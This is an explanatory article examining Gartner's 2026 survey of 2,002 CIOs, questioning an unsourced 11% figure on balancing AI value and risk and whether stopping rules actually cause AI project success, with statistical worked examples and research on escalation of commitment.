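# Gartner's 2026 survey of CIOs on AI value, AI risk and when to stop AI projects

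## What did Gartner report in Orlando, and whom did it survey?

In October 2026 Gartner, an American firm that sells research and advice about business technology, presented a survey of 2,002 chief information officers (CIOs) and other technology executives at its conference in Orlando, Florida. A CIO runs an organisation's information technology, and in many companies now also decides which AI systems to try, buy and switch off. Gartner reported that only 11% of these executives balance the value of AI with its risk, and that the successful ones set rules for stopping AI projects, both during a trial and after a system is in regular use.

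The 11% figure needs checking because news accounts of Gartner's announcements in Orlando include many other figures but not that one, and its meaning depends on a survey question that nobody has quoted. Those accounts do include the claim about stopping rules, but it rests on comparing groups of executives who were surveyed only once, which doesn't show whether the rules caused the success.

### The terms, in one example

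Suppose a motor insurer employs 400 claims handlers. Its CIO wants to try an AI assistant that reads the claim form, the policy and the photographs of the damage, then drafts a decision for the handler to approve or change. The CIO gives it to 20 handlers for three months as a pilot, a limited trial to decide whether to deploy the system. If the company then gives the assistant to all 400 handlers for everyday claims, the system is in production, meaning regular use for real work.

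Good pilot results can mislead, because the 20 handlers may be volunteers who like new software and the claims may be simple ones. In Gartner's *Scaling AI Means Closing the Risk Gap* (2026), the analyst Rita Sallam warns that tests in limited, controlled settings create an illusion of safety and hide operational, financial and security weaknesses that emerge at scale. The insurer may also pay its supplier each time the assistant reads a file, so a claim with forty photographs costs more than one for a scratched door. This is a run-time cost, as opposed to the price of buying or building the system. In *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI*, an article for the South African trade site IT-Online, Gibson (2026) cites the Gartner analyst Alicia Mullery, who says traditional technology costs are largely predictable, while AI costs are "probabilistic and determined at run time".

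So far a person has made every decision, but an AI agent carries out a task over several steps, using software tools, with limited human direction. The insurer's agent might check the policy, ask a garage for an estimate, write to the customer and order the payment, leaving a handler to look only at claims above £2,000. The industry calls these systems "agentic". An agent may send a wrong payment before anyone sees the mistake, which a person could have caught in an assistant's draft.

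This explains the interest in AI governance, the rules, roles and checks by which an organisation decides what its AI systems may do and who answers for them. For the insurer these would include the £2,000 limit, a log of the agent's actions, and a named manager who has to explain a wrongly refused claim. At Gartner's Barcelona conference in November, the analyst Daryl Plummer compared such restraints to the brakes on a racing car. *Gartner says CIOs must apply the brakes on AI* (Martins, 2026) gives two of his examples, stricter policies on data use and limits on access to models.

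A stopping rule is a criterion that an organisation sets in advance for ending a pilot or withdrawing a system from production. Before the trial starts, the insurer might write down that it will drop the assistant unless handlers settle claims at least 15% faster with no more errors than before. Production needs a separate rule, for instance that the insurer will withdraw the assistant if it costs more than it saves for two quarters in a row. Setting the rule in advance matters because, after three months, the CIO has committed a team and a reputation to the project, and a gain of 6% can start to look promising.

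### What Gartner sells

Gartner is a listed company that describes its product as "actionable, objective business and technology insights" (Gartner, 2025). It sells to both buyers and suppliers of technology. A CIO can buy research, confidential consultations with analysts, consulting projects and reviews of suppliers' proposals that help in negotiations. Suppliers can exhibit at Gartner's conferences and get help with what Gartner calls the "AI vendor race" on its website, in a market it puts at $1 trillion (Gartner, 2026). They also use Gartner's findings in their own marketing. For example, *2026 CIO Agenda*, from the technology vendor RapidScale, promotes last year's edition of the research with Gartner's permission and a notice that Gartner endorses no vendor.

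Gartner's published surveys also serve as advertising. In March 2026, Gartner's *Analyst Take* (2026) reported that clients were asking most often how to expand AI across the organisation and move pilots into production. The survey addresses that concern, and the firm's articles tend to pair each problem with advice. Gartner's *CIO Planning for 2027* (2026), based on the same survey, sets out four problems, follows each with recommendations, and ends with a heading for further documents that clients can read. One recommendation is to terminate any AI investment that cannot demonstrate business value within 90 days. Gartner's *Accelerate Enterprise AI Value Realization at Scale* follows the same pattern. It opens by stating that most AI initiatives stall, then offers a guide to fixing the problem and describes how Gartner works with its clients.

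Gartner changed its recommended remedy while citing the same survey figures, which is a good reason to keep the figures and the remedies apart. On 20 October, *AI risk is rising faster than AI value* (Gibson, 2026) reported that Gartner wanted companies to coordinate their AI decisions through an "AI Central Bank", and quoted the analyst Kristin Moyer as saying, "It's not about centralisation." By 13 November, *AI risk is growing faster than AI value* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the recommended body was a "Flywheel governor", which Moyer described as "a centralised decision-authority". She cited the same two percentages from the survey both times. Those percentages may well show that companies have a problem with governance, but they cannot show which of the two bodies would solve it.

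Gartner benefits when the problems it sells advice on look widespread, and it chooses which survey answers to announce. That is reason enough to ask how it worded the questions and found its respondents. These concerns don't make the numbers wrong, though. Gartner's clients would presumably notice if its advice kept failing, and its call to abandon weak AI projects sooner is unlikely to please the vendors who exhibit at its conferences.

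### The conference and its two press releases

The IT Symposium/Xpo ran in Orlando from 19 to 22 October 2026. Gartner holds the event in several countries, and the 2026 Australian edition was in September and the Barcelona edition in November. For Orlando, Gartner promised exhibitors and more than 130 of its own analysts on site, and it listed agentic AI among the featured topics.

Gartner issued two press releases on the opening day, and they are easy to confuse. One, whose title begins "Gartner Survey Finds Only 13 Percent of CIOs Say", covers the survey of 2,002 executives. The 13% are those who say their enterprise has had significant or transformational value from AI. Gibson relays the release's contents at length, and Torres (2026), in *CIOs unprepared for agentic workforce shift*, a brief for the trade publication CIO Dive, adds remarks from Mullery. The claims about stopping rules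 come from this release and concern a group Gartner calls vanguards, CIOs who report both better business outcomes and a chief executive who sees high value in AI.

The theme of weighing value against risk belongs to the other release, "Gartner Says AI Risk is Rising Faster Than AI Value" (Gartner, 2026). As Gibson shows, that release draws on three surveys: one of more than 1,000 heads of business functions, one of more than 2,000 CIOs and technology executives, and one of 303 CIOs and managers of IT risk. The second is almost certainly the survey of 2,002. Moyer said that 71% of organisations expect to deploy agentic AI within 12 months. Elsewhere, Gartner reports that 37% of the 2,002 had already deployed AI agents and another 34% planned to do so within the year, which adds up to the same 71%.

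These results had appeared before Orlando. Gartner (2026) had scheduled a webinar on them for 25 August, and *CIO Planning for 2027*, dated 31 August, includes the 13% figure.

### The 2,002 respondents

Gartner collected responses from May to July 2026. It names each survey after the year its clients are planning for, so this one is the 2027 CIO and Technology Executive Survey, and the resulting report is the 2027 CIO and Technology Executive Agenda. Gartner provides its *2027 CIO Agenda Preview* to anyone who fills in a contact form. Last year, it referred clients to the full report for more information.

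The public accounts contain little about the respondents beyond their number and job titles. The webinar notice describes them as technology leaders "worldwide". The accounts don't include a breakdown by region, industry or company size, the response rate, how Gartner recruited respondents, or the split between CIOs and other executives. Without that split, a reader cannot tell whether results stated as shares of "CIOs" and those stated as shares of "respondents" cover the same people.

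The previous year's survey had 2,501 respondents, who answered in May and June 2025. Gartner said the sample had "representation from all geographies, revenue bands, as well as public and private industry sectors". This is vague, but it is more than the accounts of the 2026 survey offer. Gartner gave more detail for older editions, reporting 3,186 respondents in 88 countries for the 2025 edition and 2,457 in 84 countries for the 2024 edition, along with the total revenue and IT spending of their organisations. The 2026 survey's sample is smaller than all three.

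The drop of 499 people since last year, or 20%, matters less than it may seem. In a random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error for a share *p* is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The margin of error for a share of 50% is 2.2 percentage points with 2,002 respondents and 2.0 points with 2,501. Smaller shares have narrower margins. For example, a result of 4% among 2,002 respondents, or about 80 people, has a margin of 0.9 points.

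But the formula is valid only if every CIO had the same chance of being in the sample, and a large sample does not correct for biased recruitment. If Gartner drew mainly on its own clients and conference visitors, the results describe companies that pay for technology advice, which may be bigger than most and further along with AI. Their CIOs may also have heard Gartner recommend stopping rules before it asked whether they had any.

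The same gap affects comparisons between years. In the 2025 survey, 64% of technology executives planned to deploy agentic AI within 24 months. In the 2026 survey, 37% had deployed it and 34% planned to within 12 months. Use of AI agents very probably grew between the surveys, but it is impossible to work out how much of the difference comes from growth, because the time spans differ and the mix of countries and industries may have changed too.

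### Budgets, ownership and staff

Much of what Gartner has published from the survey concerns money. Gartner projects that IT budgets will grow by an average of 3.7% in 2027, while funding for agentic AI will grow by 31.8%. Pressure to deliver savings through AI is growing for 58% of CIOs, but 51% expect AI to raise the total cost of technology over its lifetime, and only 36% of respondents believe they will meet their cost-cutting targets. Control over spending is also spreading beyond central IT. Other departments already develop an average of 15.3% of technology solutions, and 80% of technology executives expect AI to increase the number of such solutions by 2030. Yet 73% of enterprises have no plans for rules on who owns these systems and who pays for them. At the insurer, for example, the claims department could build its own agent while the CIO remained accountable for it.

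Of the respondents, 40% expect to employ more IT staff in 2027 and 37% expect no change. The other 23% foresee cuts or gave no clear answer. According to Gibson's article, AI makes technology cheaper and easier to produce, which raises demand for technology work. Hiring plans are strongest in data and analytics (56%) and cybersecurity (54%). If both questions went to the same people, at least 16% of respondents expect a bigger data team in a department that does not grow overall. A shortage of talent worries 44% of CIOs, but only 4% have explicit plans to redesign jobs for people who will work alongside AI agents. The 40% figure is a forecast by executives about their own departments, and Gartner points out that it conflicts with the staff savings their companies expect from AI.

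## Where does the 11% figure come from, and what does it measure?

The source of the 11% figure and the exact wording of the question behind it are unknown. The figure does not appear in Gibson's article on the survey or in his article on value and risk, which relay at length Gartner's two Orlando press releases, the obvious places to look for it.

The 11% figure could still come from Gartner, whose analysts use figures on stage that they leave out of their press material. At the Barcelona keynote, Martins heard Plummer say that a successful AI project now costs 18 times more than it did two years ago, but Gibson's November article on the same advice doesn't include that figure. Mullery spoke in Orlando on 19 October, the day Gartner issued the survey release, and a journalist in the room could have copied the 11% from a slide. The figure could also come from the full report for clients.

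The word "balance" comes from the keynote rather than the survey release. Gartner's analysts used it there as advice, telling CIOs that they must balance value and risk. The claim that 11% already do so turns that advice into a measurement, which requires a definition of "balanced". Defining it is difficult because Gartner, as Gibson reports, holds that no single balance suits everyone, and that an organisation may rightly lean towards value or risk depending on its strategy and appetite for risk. A hospital and a games studio could both have the right balance with very different amounts of caution, so the survey would probably have had to rely on CIOs' ratings of themselves.

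### A possible mix-up with a September survey

Gartner published an 11% figure on AI about seven weeks before Orlando, in a release on how few organisations have expanded AI across several business units. Roughly 11% of respondents did not know what their function, meaning a department such as finance or marketing, spent on AI in 2025. Gartner surveyed 1,303 respondents between January and April 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *Businesses still battle to scale AI*).

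The match between the two figures is probably a coincidence, because Gartner publishes so many percentages that some of the small ones are bound to match. The two claims are distantly related, since a department that doesn't know what it spent on AI can't judge whether the spending was worthwhile. But for one claim to have come from the other, somebody would have had to change the meaning of the figure and also attach it to a different survey with 2,002 respondents.

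### An answer about whether value or risk is growing faster

According to the keynote release, CIOs and IT leaders say AI risk is growing faster than AI value. A survey question behind that claim might well have offered three answers: risk is growing faster, value is growing faster, or both are growing at about the same pace. Gibson's article on the release gives no percentages for these answers. If 11% chose "about the same", a journalist might naturally describe them as having the two in balance.

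Gartner's diagram of the problem, the "Value-Risk Flywheel", has the same three possibilities. According to Gibson, it can be "value-heavy, neutral, or risk-heavy". This is still a guess about the question, because its text is not public.

If the guess is right, the 11% measures how fast CIOs think AI value and risk are growing, which is a poor guide to how well they manage them. Suppose the motor insurer's AI agent saves £1 million more this year than last, while its mistaken payments also rise by £1 million. The CIO could truthfully answer that value and risk are growing at the same pace, even though nobody at the company has done anything to balance them. Another insurer might launch its first agent under strict limits and still see risk grow faster than value, because it had almost no AI risk the year before.

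It is also unclear who would have answered such a question. Gibson's article does not tie the claim about risk growing faster to any of the three surveys that Gartner cites. The smallest survey had 303 respondents, 11% of whom would be about 33 people. It also found that only 25% of CIOs align technology risk with business risk. This is the closest published figure to a measure of balance, but aligning two kinds of risk is different from weighing risk against value.

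### The share of vanguards

The 11% could also be the share of respondents Gartner calls vanguards, since the claim goes on to describe the "successful" CIOs who set stopping rules, and those are the vanguards. If they made up 11% of the 2,002 respondents, or about 220 people, a writer who drew on both press releases could have described them in the language of the keynote. This is also a guess, because Gibson's article on the survey doesn't give the vanguards' share.

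Gartner requires a vanguard to have both better performance on business outcomes and, in the words Gibson relays, "high CEO-perceived AI value". The published definition does not include how much better the performance must be, compared with whom, or the threshold for "high".

For the second condition, the survey recorded what CIOs and other technology executives believed their chief executives thought about AI's value. Torres describes the group as top performers with AI whose chief executives report value from it, which could be misread as meaning that Gartner surveyed the chief executives. CIOs who have promoted AI to their chief executives may not be the best judges of whether those executives are convinced.

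Neither condition concerns risk. The insurer could remove the £2,000 limit on its agent's payments and stop keeping a log. If customers then got their money within the hour, the company's results improved and the chief executive was delighted, the CIO could qualify as a vanguard, at least until a large fraud occurred. A more careful CIO who withdrew a profitable but dangerous agent might not qualify, because the company would lose the income and the chief executive might be annoyed. Vanguards may be more careful than their peers in practice, but the definition doesn't require it. If the 11% is the share of vanguards, it doesn't measure how many CIOs "balance the value of AI with its risk".

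#### Why a combined definition produces a small group

Far fewer CIOs usually meet two conditions than meet one. The share who meet both is the share who meet the first multiplied by the share of those who also meet the second. If 30% of CIOs meet each condition, and meeting one makes a CIO no more or less likely to meet the other, then 9% meet both (0.3 × 0.3). If 33% meet each, about 11% meet both.

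The conditions are probably related, since a company with good results is more likely to have a satisfied chief executive. If half of the CIOs who met the outcomes condition also met the AI condition, the combined group would be 15%. If all of them did, it would be 30%.

The size of the group therefore depends heavily on where Gartner set the thresholds. If Gartner had set them so that half of all CIOs met each condition, and the conditions were independent, the group would be 25% of CIOs with no change in how any company used AI. So the 11% figure partly reflects Gartner's choices, not just the state of the industry.

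#### The published 13%

The 13% in Gartner's headline is the share of CIOs who report significant or transformational value from AI, about 260 respondents. Because these are the top ratings on the scale, the other 87% may include many CIOs who see moderate value. In Gartner's separate survey of more than 1,000 heads of business functions, 58% reported "some positive value". The two results are compatible because the 58% figure uses a lower threshold and comes from different respondents.

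The 13% doesn't measure balance either, since a company can get transformational value from AI while taking enormous risks. But it does help test the vanguard explanation. If the condition about the chief executive's view is as strict as the headline question, and the same CIOs meet both, vanguards can't exceed 13% of the sample. For vanguards to make up 11%, about 85% of the CIOs in the 13% group would also have to show better business outcomes. That is a high share, although the two measures may overlap heavily. If the condition is looser, vanguards could easily make up 11%.

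Gartner's other results don't settle the matter. The 4% of organisations with explicit plans to redesign jobs around AI agents are 2.4 times more likely to be vanguards. Suppose this means that the share of vanguards is 2.4 times as large among them as among the rest. If *b* is the share among organisations without such plans, the overall share is

0.04 × 2.4*b* + 0.96*b* = 1.056*b*.

Since 2.4*b* cannot be more than 100%, *b* is at most about 42% and the overall share of vanguards is at most 44%. A share of 11% is therefore possible, as is any other share up to 44%. If 11% is right, about 25% of the organisations with redesign plans were vanguards, compared with 10% of the others. Only about 80 respondents had such plans, so the 25% would be about 20 people.

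### How precise could the 11% be?

If all 2,002 people answered the question and were a random sample, the 95% margin of error on the 11% figure would be about 1.4 percentage points either way, or a range of 9.6% to 12.4%. If the figure came from the survey of 303 people instead, the margin would be 3.5 points.

Biased recruitment can cause a much larger error. Imagine that 14% of Gartner's clients balance value and risk but only 4% of other companies do, and that clients are 20% of all companies. The true share is then

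0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 4% = 6%.

If clients make up 70% of the people who answer, the survey result is

0.7 × 14% + 0.3 × 4% = 11%.

The error is five points, more than three times the official margin of error. Doubling the sample would shrink that margin to about one point, but the result would stay at 11%, still five points off. The shares in this example are invented, and the real bias could be smaller or in the opposite direction.

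The wording of the question could matter even more. Few CIOs would like to admit that they don't weigh risk against value, so a plain yes-or-no question would probably produce a figure far above 11%. The low figure suggests that the survey either used a demanding definition or asked about something else.

### The "digital vanguard" of 2024

Gartner had already used the word "vanguard" in October 2024, for a small group whose digital initiatives met or exceeded their business outcome targets 71% of the time. The average across companies was 48%. This "digital vanguard" included executives from outside IT as well as CIOs, because Gartner had added answers from 1,126 non-IT executives to its usual survey.

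According to Gartner, the digital vanguard stood out because its CIOs shared responsibility for building digital systems with their colleagues in other departments. Executives in the group devoted 35% of their departments' staff to technology work, compared with 21% for their peers, and met their CIOs four times as often. Two-thirds of the group's CIOs helped other departments forecast which digital skills they would need, versus 22% of other CIOs.

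The 2024 and 2026 groups have little in common except the name. In 2024 Gartner measured success by how many digital initiatives of any kind met their targets, and its description didn't mention the chief executive's opinion of AI. A CIO with an excellent record on ordinary software projects could have belonged to the digital vanguard in 2024 but not in 2026, because the company had barely started with AI. Gartner's 2024 announcement also doesn't give the group's share of respondents, so even if the 11% turns out to be the share of vanguards in 2026, it can't show whether such companies have become more common.

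The older announcement also doesn't make clear how Gartner picked the digital vanguard. If Gartner selected people for sharing responsibility and then found that they met more of their targets, the 71% is a finding. If it selected them for meeting their targets, a high rate is guaranteed, and luck alone could produce much of it. Suppose every company runs ten digital initiatives, each with a 48% chance of success. About 14% of companies would succeed with seven or more by chance, and their average success rate would be 74%, above the digital vanguard's 71%.

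The 2026 definition is clearer on this point because it selects CIOs by their reported results, so some of them will be in the group because they had a good year.

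## Does the survey show that stopping rules make AI projects succeed?

The survey shows that organisations with stopping rules are more likely to be vanguards, but not that the rules caused their success. The link is probably too strong to be due to chance, though one of Gartner's figures suggests that other differences between companies explain much of it.

According to Gibson, 31% of CIOs have guidelines for deciding when an AI pilot should not move to production. Their organisations are "2.3 times more likely" to be vanguards, whose CIOs report better business outcomes and a chief executive who sees high value in AI. Only 17% have guidelines for abandoning low-value AI already in production, and their organisations are 2.6 times more likely to be vanguards. The figure is 2.4 times for the 4% who have plans to redesign jobs around AI agents.

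"Guidelines" may be looser than strict stopping rules. The motor insurer's CIO could truthfully answer yes because a policy document mentions ending disappointing projects, even if nobody has set a 15% threshold or a date for checking it.

### What "2.3 times more likely" means

Gartner's wording does not specify the comparison group. The most natural reading is a risk ratio: the share of vanguards among organisations with the practice, divided by the share among organisations without it. On that reading, one can calculate what share of vanguards have each rule without knowing how many vanguards there are.

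Let *p* be the share of all organisations with the practice, *R* the risk ratio and *b* the share of vanguards among organisations without the practice. Vanguards with the practice are then *pRb* of the whole sample, and vanguards without it are (1 − *p*)*b*. Since *b* cancels out, the share of vanguards who have the practice is

*pR* / (*pR* + 1 − *p*).

About 51% of the vanguards have a rule for ending pilots (0.713 / 1.403), and about 35% have one for withdrawing systems from production (0.442 / 1.272). Many organisations do well by Gartner's definition without either rule.

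Gartner may instead have compared organisations that have the practice with the average of all respondents. In that case, the share of vanguards with the practice is *pR*, which gives higher results.

| Practice | CIOs who report it | Published multiple | Vanguards with it, if the comparison is with organisations without it | Vanguards with it, if the comparison is with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
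| Guidelines for not moving a pilot to production | 31% | 2.3 | 51% | 71% |
| Guidelines for abandoning low-value AI in production | 17% | 2.6 | 35% | 44% |
| Plans to redesign roles for work with AI agents | 4% | 2.4 | 9% | 10% |

The choice of figures matters most for the pilot rule, which half of the vanguards lack on the lower figures but most have on the higher ones. Even on the higher figures, more than half lack a production rule.

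### How many organisations with the rules succeed

The survey's public results don't include how often organisations with a stopping rule become vanguards, which a company considering such a rule would want to know. Calculating this requires the overall share of vanguards, which is not public. If that share were 11%, the unsourced figure from the news report, about 18% of organisations with the pilot rule would be vanguards, compared with 8% of those without it. For the production rule, the shares would be about 22% with the rule and 9% without it.

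On these numbers, more than four in five organisations with a pilot rule are not vanguards. If the rule caused the entire difference, giving one to every company would raise the share of vanguards from 11% to 18%. The increase could be smaller if Gartner counts outcomes as "better" only when they beat those of other companies, because then not every company can be a vanguard, even if all of them adopt the same practice.

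Under the same assumption, with 11% vanguards and a random sample, the 95% margin of error runs from roughly 1.8 to 2.9 for the pilot multiple and from 2.0 to 3.3 for the production multiple. The job-redesign multiple would rest on only about 20 vanguards, so its range is wider, from 1.6 to 3.6. A multiple of 1 would mean no link, and all three ranges are well above it. But they overlap so much that the survey can't show which practice has the strongest link with success. The gap between 2.3 for pilot rules and 2.6 for production rules is no reason to think production rules matter more.

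The two stopping rules may also be in use at largely the same companies. A CIO who has decided when to withdraw a live system has probably also decided when to end a trial. If every organisation with a production rule also had a pilot rule, 22% of those with both rules would be vanguards, against 13% of those with only the pilot rule and 8% of those with neither. Most of the pilot rule's apparent advantage would then come from companies that have both rules. Gibson's article doesn't include the overlap, so the two multiples shouldn't count as separate evidence.

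### The job-redesign plans

The 2.4 multiple for job-redesign plans is the best reason in Gartner's data to doubt that stopping rules explain the vanguards' success. A plan to redesign jobs can't improve results until someone carries it out. Some of the 80 or so organisations may have started, but Gartner asked about having plans, and most respondents had not yet deployed any AI agents.

So good management, long experience with AI or some other factor probably explains most of the link between these plans and success. That factor seems able to produce a multiple of about 2.4 for a practice that has had little time to work, and it could also produce the multiples of 2.3 and 2.6 for stopping rules.

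Comparing stopping rules with more practices would help, and Gartner has data on some. Gibson reports that only 21% of organisations have governance capabilities for agentic AI. Gartner also asked about rules for who owns and pays for technology built outside central IT. Gibson's articles give no figure for how much more likely organisations with either practice are to be vanguards. If organisations with agent governance were also about twice as likely to be vanguards, stopping rules would look like one of many habits of a well-organised company. If they were about as likely to be vanguards as organisations without it, Gartner would have a much better case that stopping rules are special.

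It is also unclear how many practices Gartner tested before choosing which to announce. Testing many practices and publishing the largest multiples tends to exaggerate them, because some practices rank at the top partly by luck. In a sample this large, luck alone is unlikely to produce a multiple of 2.3 where there is no link, but it could raise a true 2.0 to 2.3.

### Companies at different stages

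A company with no AI in production has little reason to write a rule for withdrawing it, and can't have gained much value from AI. This alone could make having a production rule correlate with success.

Imagine 1,000 companies, of which 400 use AI widely and 600 have barely begun. Of the 400, 100 are vanguards and 160 have a production rule. Suppose the rule makes no difference to success, so a quarter of these companies are vanguards whether they have the rule (40 of 160) or not (60 of 240). Of the 600 beginners, 10 are vanguards and 10 others have a rule.

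Of the 1,000 companies, 11% are vanguards and 17% have the rule, as in the illustration above. Of the 170 companies with the rule, 40 are vanguards, or 24%. Of the 830 without it, 70 are vanguards, or 8%. Companies with the rule are therefore 2.8 times as likely to be vanguards, which is more than Gartner's 2.6, even though the rule had no effect. The stages in this example are invented, and real companies don't divide so sharply. Gartner may also have asked only companies with AI in production, which would remove much of the problem.

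An earlier Gartner survey has a similar weakness. Gartner (2025) reported that 45% of leaders in organisations with high "AI maturity" kept AI projects in production for at least three years, compared with 20% in organisations with low maturity. Gartner questioned 432 people once, in late 2024, so a project had to start by late 2021 to have lasted three years. A company that began using AI in 2023 could not have had a project that old, however well it chose its projects. Gartner nevertheless concluded that choosing projects by value and feasibility, along with robust governance and engineering, "ensures the longevity" of AI projects.

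Size and industry could have the same effect as stage. A large bank usually has a department that reviews projects and a template for ending them. It also has the data and engineers to get more out of AI than a small manufacturer. The bank would then have both a stopping rule and better results, even if it never used the rule.

### Success before the rules

Good results can also lead a company to adopt stopping rules. If the insurer's first claims assistant saves £3 million, the board may let the CIO hire somebody to manage all the company's AI projects, and that person may write a stopping rule in the first month. In a survey the following summer, this insurer would look the same as one that wrote the rule first and then succeeded.

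Bad results can also lead companies to adopt rules. An insurer that has just wasted £3 million on a failed assistant has an obvious reason to write a stopping rule. If many companies did this, the rules would look less useful in the survey than they are, because the group with rules would include companies still recovering from failures. Gartner's published questions don't cover when a company adopted its guidelines, so the figures don't show which of the two sequences is more common.

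Cooperative business partners may explain both the stopping rules and the projects' success. In Gibson's article, Mullery calls setting and keeping to these criteria "a team sport" and says CIOs need business partners who are willing to walk away from low-value investments. A CIO with such partners would find it easier to agree on a stopping rule, and probably also to choose useful projects and get staff to use them, with or without the rule.

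### One person reports both the rule and the result

In the survey, the same person reports whether the company has guidelines, how well it performs and what the chief executive thinks of AI. People who know a company is doing well tend to think better of everything about it, which psychologists call the halo effect.

*Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, an article by the strategy professor Phil Rosenzweig (2007), opens with the computer maker Dell. In February 2005, Dell was first in *Fortune* magazine's list of the world's most admired companies. Two years later, with performance slumping, Michael Dell removed the chief executive, and *Business Week* wrote that the company had "succumbed to complacency" in its faith in its business model.

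Staw showed in the 1970s that the effect could arise without any real difference to observe. In *Attribution of the "causes" of performance*, groups forecast a company's sales and earnings from its financial data. Staw then told some groups, at random, that they had done well and others that they had done badly. People told that their group had done well described it as more cohesive, more motivated and better at communicating.

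Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. Collins, in *Assessing business performance*, discusses a ranking that put Apple first on all nine attributes, including social responsibility, people management and product quality. Collins doubts that people who answer nine such questions have nine separate opinions: "They just give their general impression nine times." A larger sample doesn't help either, because it repeats the same bias more often. Rosenzweig, in McKinsey Quarterly, makes this criticism of studies by researchers who boast about how much data they have.

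Managers at two insurers might sometimes drop weak AI projects after a difficult meeting, without any written criterion. The CIO at the insurer with good results may think of those meetings and tick the box for guidelines, while the CIO at the insurer with poor results may remember the projects that dragged on and leave it blank. The survey would then record a difference in practice between two companies that behave the same way.

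It is unclear how much of the link the halo effect explains. In an article from the American Management Association, Rosenzweig blames the effect partly on "fuzzy concepts" such as leadership and culture, which are hard to measure separately from results. Whether a company has written guidelines is less fuzzy than whether it has good leaders, so the halo effect probably distorts answers to Gartner's question less than it would distort answers about the quality of a company's AI strategy. It probably has more influence on what CIOs believe their chief executives think.

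### The case for Gartner's reading

Stopping rules could plausibly help AI projects succeed, as Gartner suggests. Gartner puts the chance that an AI use case succeeds at one in five, the same as last year. If the insurer moves ten pilots into production and each costs £300,000 a year to run, it can expect to spend £2.4 million a year on eight that don't work. A rule that stops four of those would save £1.2 million a year. The insurer could spend that money on the two that work, and handlers would no longer lose time to the four it stopped.

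The saving is smaller if the rule also ends a good project. If one of the two successful systems would bring in £1 million a year, stopping it by mistake would cost the insurer £700,000 after running costs, more than half of what the rule saved. This risk is serious because, as Martins heard Plummer say in Barcelona, the one project in five that succeeds produces most of the gain. A stopping rule can therefore help or harm, depending on how well it separates good projects from bad ones.

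The finding is also more credible because stopping rules aren't part of Gartner's definition of vanguards. Gartner therefore didn't create the link by putting companies into the successful group for having such rules.

Gartner's September survey doesn't have that advantage. Clover Infotech's copy of *Gartner Survey Finds Only 22% of Organizations Have Successfully Scaled AI* describes "high performers" as companies that constantly track returns, manage AI as a portfolio and regularly reallocate or discontinue weak initiatives. These companies reported positive returns on 81% of their AI initiatives. This sounds like direct support for stopping weak projects, and Gross (2026) introduced the survey in *Fewer than 25% of enterprises have scaled AI successfully* by saying that not knowing when to shut a project down can keep companies from succeeding.

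But dropping failed projects can raise a success rate without producing more successes. An insurer with five good projects out of ten has a success rate of 50%. If it drops four of the failures and leaves them out of its survey answer, its rate rises to five out of six, or 83%. Gartner's release doesn't explain how respondents counted discontinued initiatives. It also omits the low performers' success rate and reports only that they didn't know the return on 29% of their initiatives. The 81% therefore adds little to the case for stopping rules.

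Gartner words its announcement of the October survey more carefully than its advice. The announcement describes vanguards as "more likely to establish stopping rules", a correlation that the survey supports. Mullery makes a causal claim by saying that AI is creating "a reckoning" for organisations that lack criteria for walking away. *Organizational Performance as a Dependent Variable*, a paper on research into companies, describes a common reason for moving from correlation to cause. Researchers answer to one audience that wants advice on improving performance and another that wants rigorous evidence, so some warn that their data can't show causes and then name causes anyway.

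The rules may well help somewhat. They take little effort to write, and the mechanism makes sense. But the multiples of 2.3 and 2.6 probably overstate the benefit by a lot, since stage, size, earlier success and the halo effect could all inflate them.

### Data that could separate the explanations

Gartner could test some of these explanations by comparing companies of similar size, in the same industry, with similar numbers of AI systems in production. It may already have the survey answers to do this. If the multiple for the production rule fell from 2.6 to about 1.2 within such groups, stage and size would explain most of it, but they would explain very little if it stayed near 2.6.

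To find out whether success or the rules came first, Gartner would have to survey the same companies more than once. It surveys CIOs every year, so it could pick companies that had similar results and no stopping rules in 2026, then check in 2028 whether those that adopted rules in 2027 had improved more than the others. Companies that adopted rules might have made other changes at the same time, so the cause would still be uncertain. Assigning rules at random in an experiment would remove that uncertainty.

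Avoiding the halo effect requires results from a source other than the CIO. Chief executives could rate the value of AI without seeing the CIO's answers. Gartner already surveyed executives outside IT for its 2024 study of the "digital vanguard". Company accounts would be even more independent, but the effect of one AI project is hard to find in them.

The most direct evidence would be a record of how many projects each company reviewed under its rules, how many it stopped, and what it did with the money saved. If companies that had stopped several weak projects did better than those whose guidelines had never affected a decision, the rules would look useful. If both groups did equally well, their success would more likely be due to other traits of companies that write guidelines, although a strict rule might also help by discouraging managers from proposing weak projects.

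## How does a company decide when to end an AI pilot?

Before a pilot starts, a company should write down what result would end it and choose someone who did not propose the project to make the decision. In experiments with executives, predetermined rules and new decision makers both helped, but rules that executives wrote for themselves had little effect.

The 31% of CIOs in Gartner's survey who have guidelines for pilots have a way to decide that a pilot should not move to production, but that decision doesn't necessarily end the pilot. The motor insurer, for example, could decide not to give its claims assistant to all 400 handlers and still let 20 of them test it for another two years.

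### Why failing projects continue

Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for investing more in a course of action despite evidence that it is failing. In the 1976 experiment that made the idea famous, Staw had participants play the financial head of a company with falling income. Some chose which of two product divisions would get an extra $10 million for development, while others read that somebody else had chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. People gave far more to a failing division if they had picked it themselves.

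Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results. In *Economics and Business Review* (2021), Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers ran it with 365 Polish speakers, who gave more money to the division that was doing better, whoever had chosen it. The researchers left out a step from the original in which people who made the first choice also justified it in writing, which may have strengthened their commitment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists a mixed result from 2022 in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. Much earlier, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek found little sign of the bias in seven comparisons involving advertising and product design.

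The wider literature supports the idea more strongly. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis of more than 35 years of research on the causes of escalation. But a meta-analysis exaggerates an effect if journals have tended to reject studies that found nothing. One cause of escalation is regret. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) reports that people are more willing to stop if they expect to regret continuing, and more willing to continue if they expect to regret stopping.

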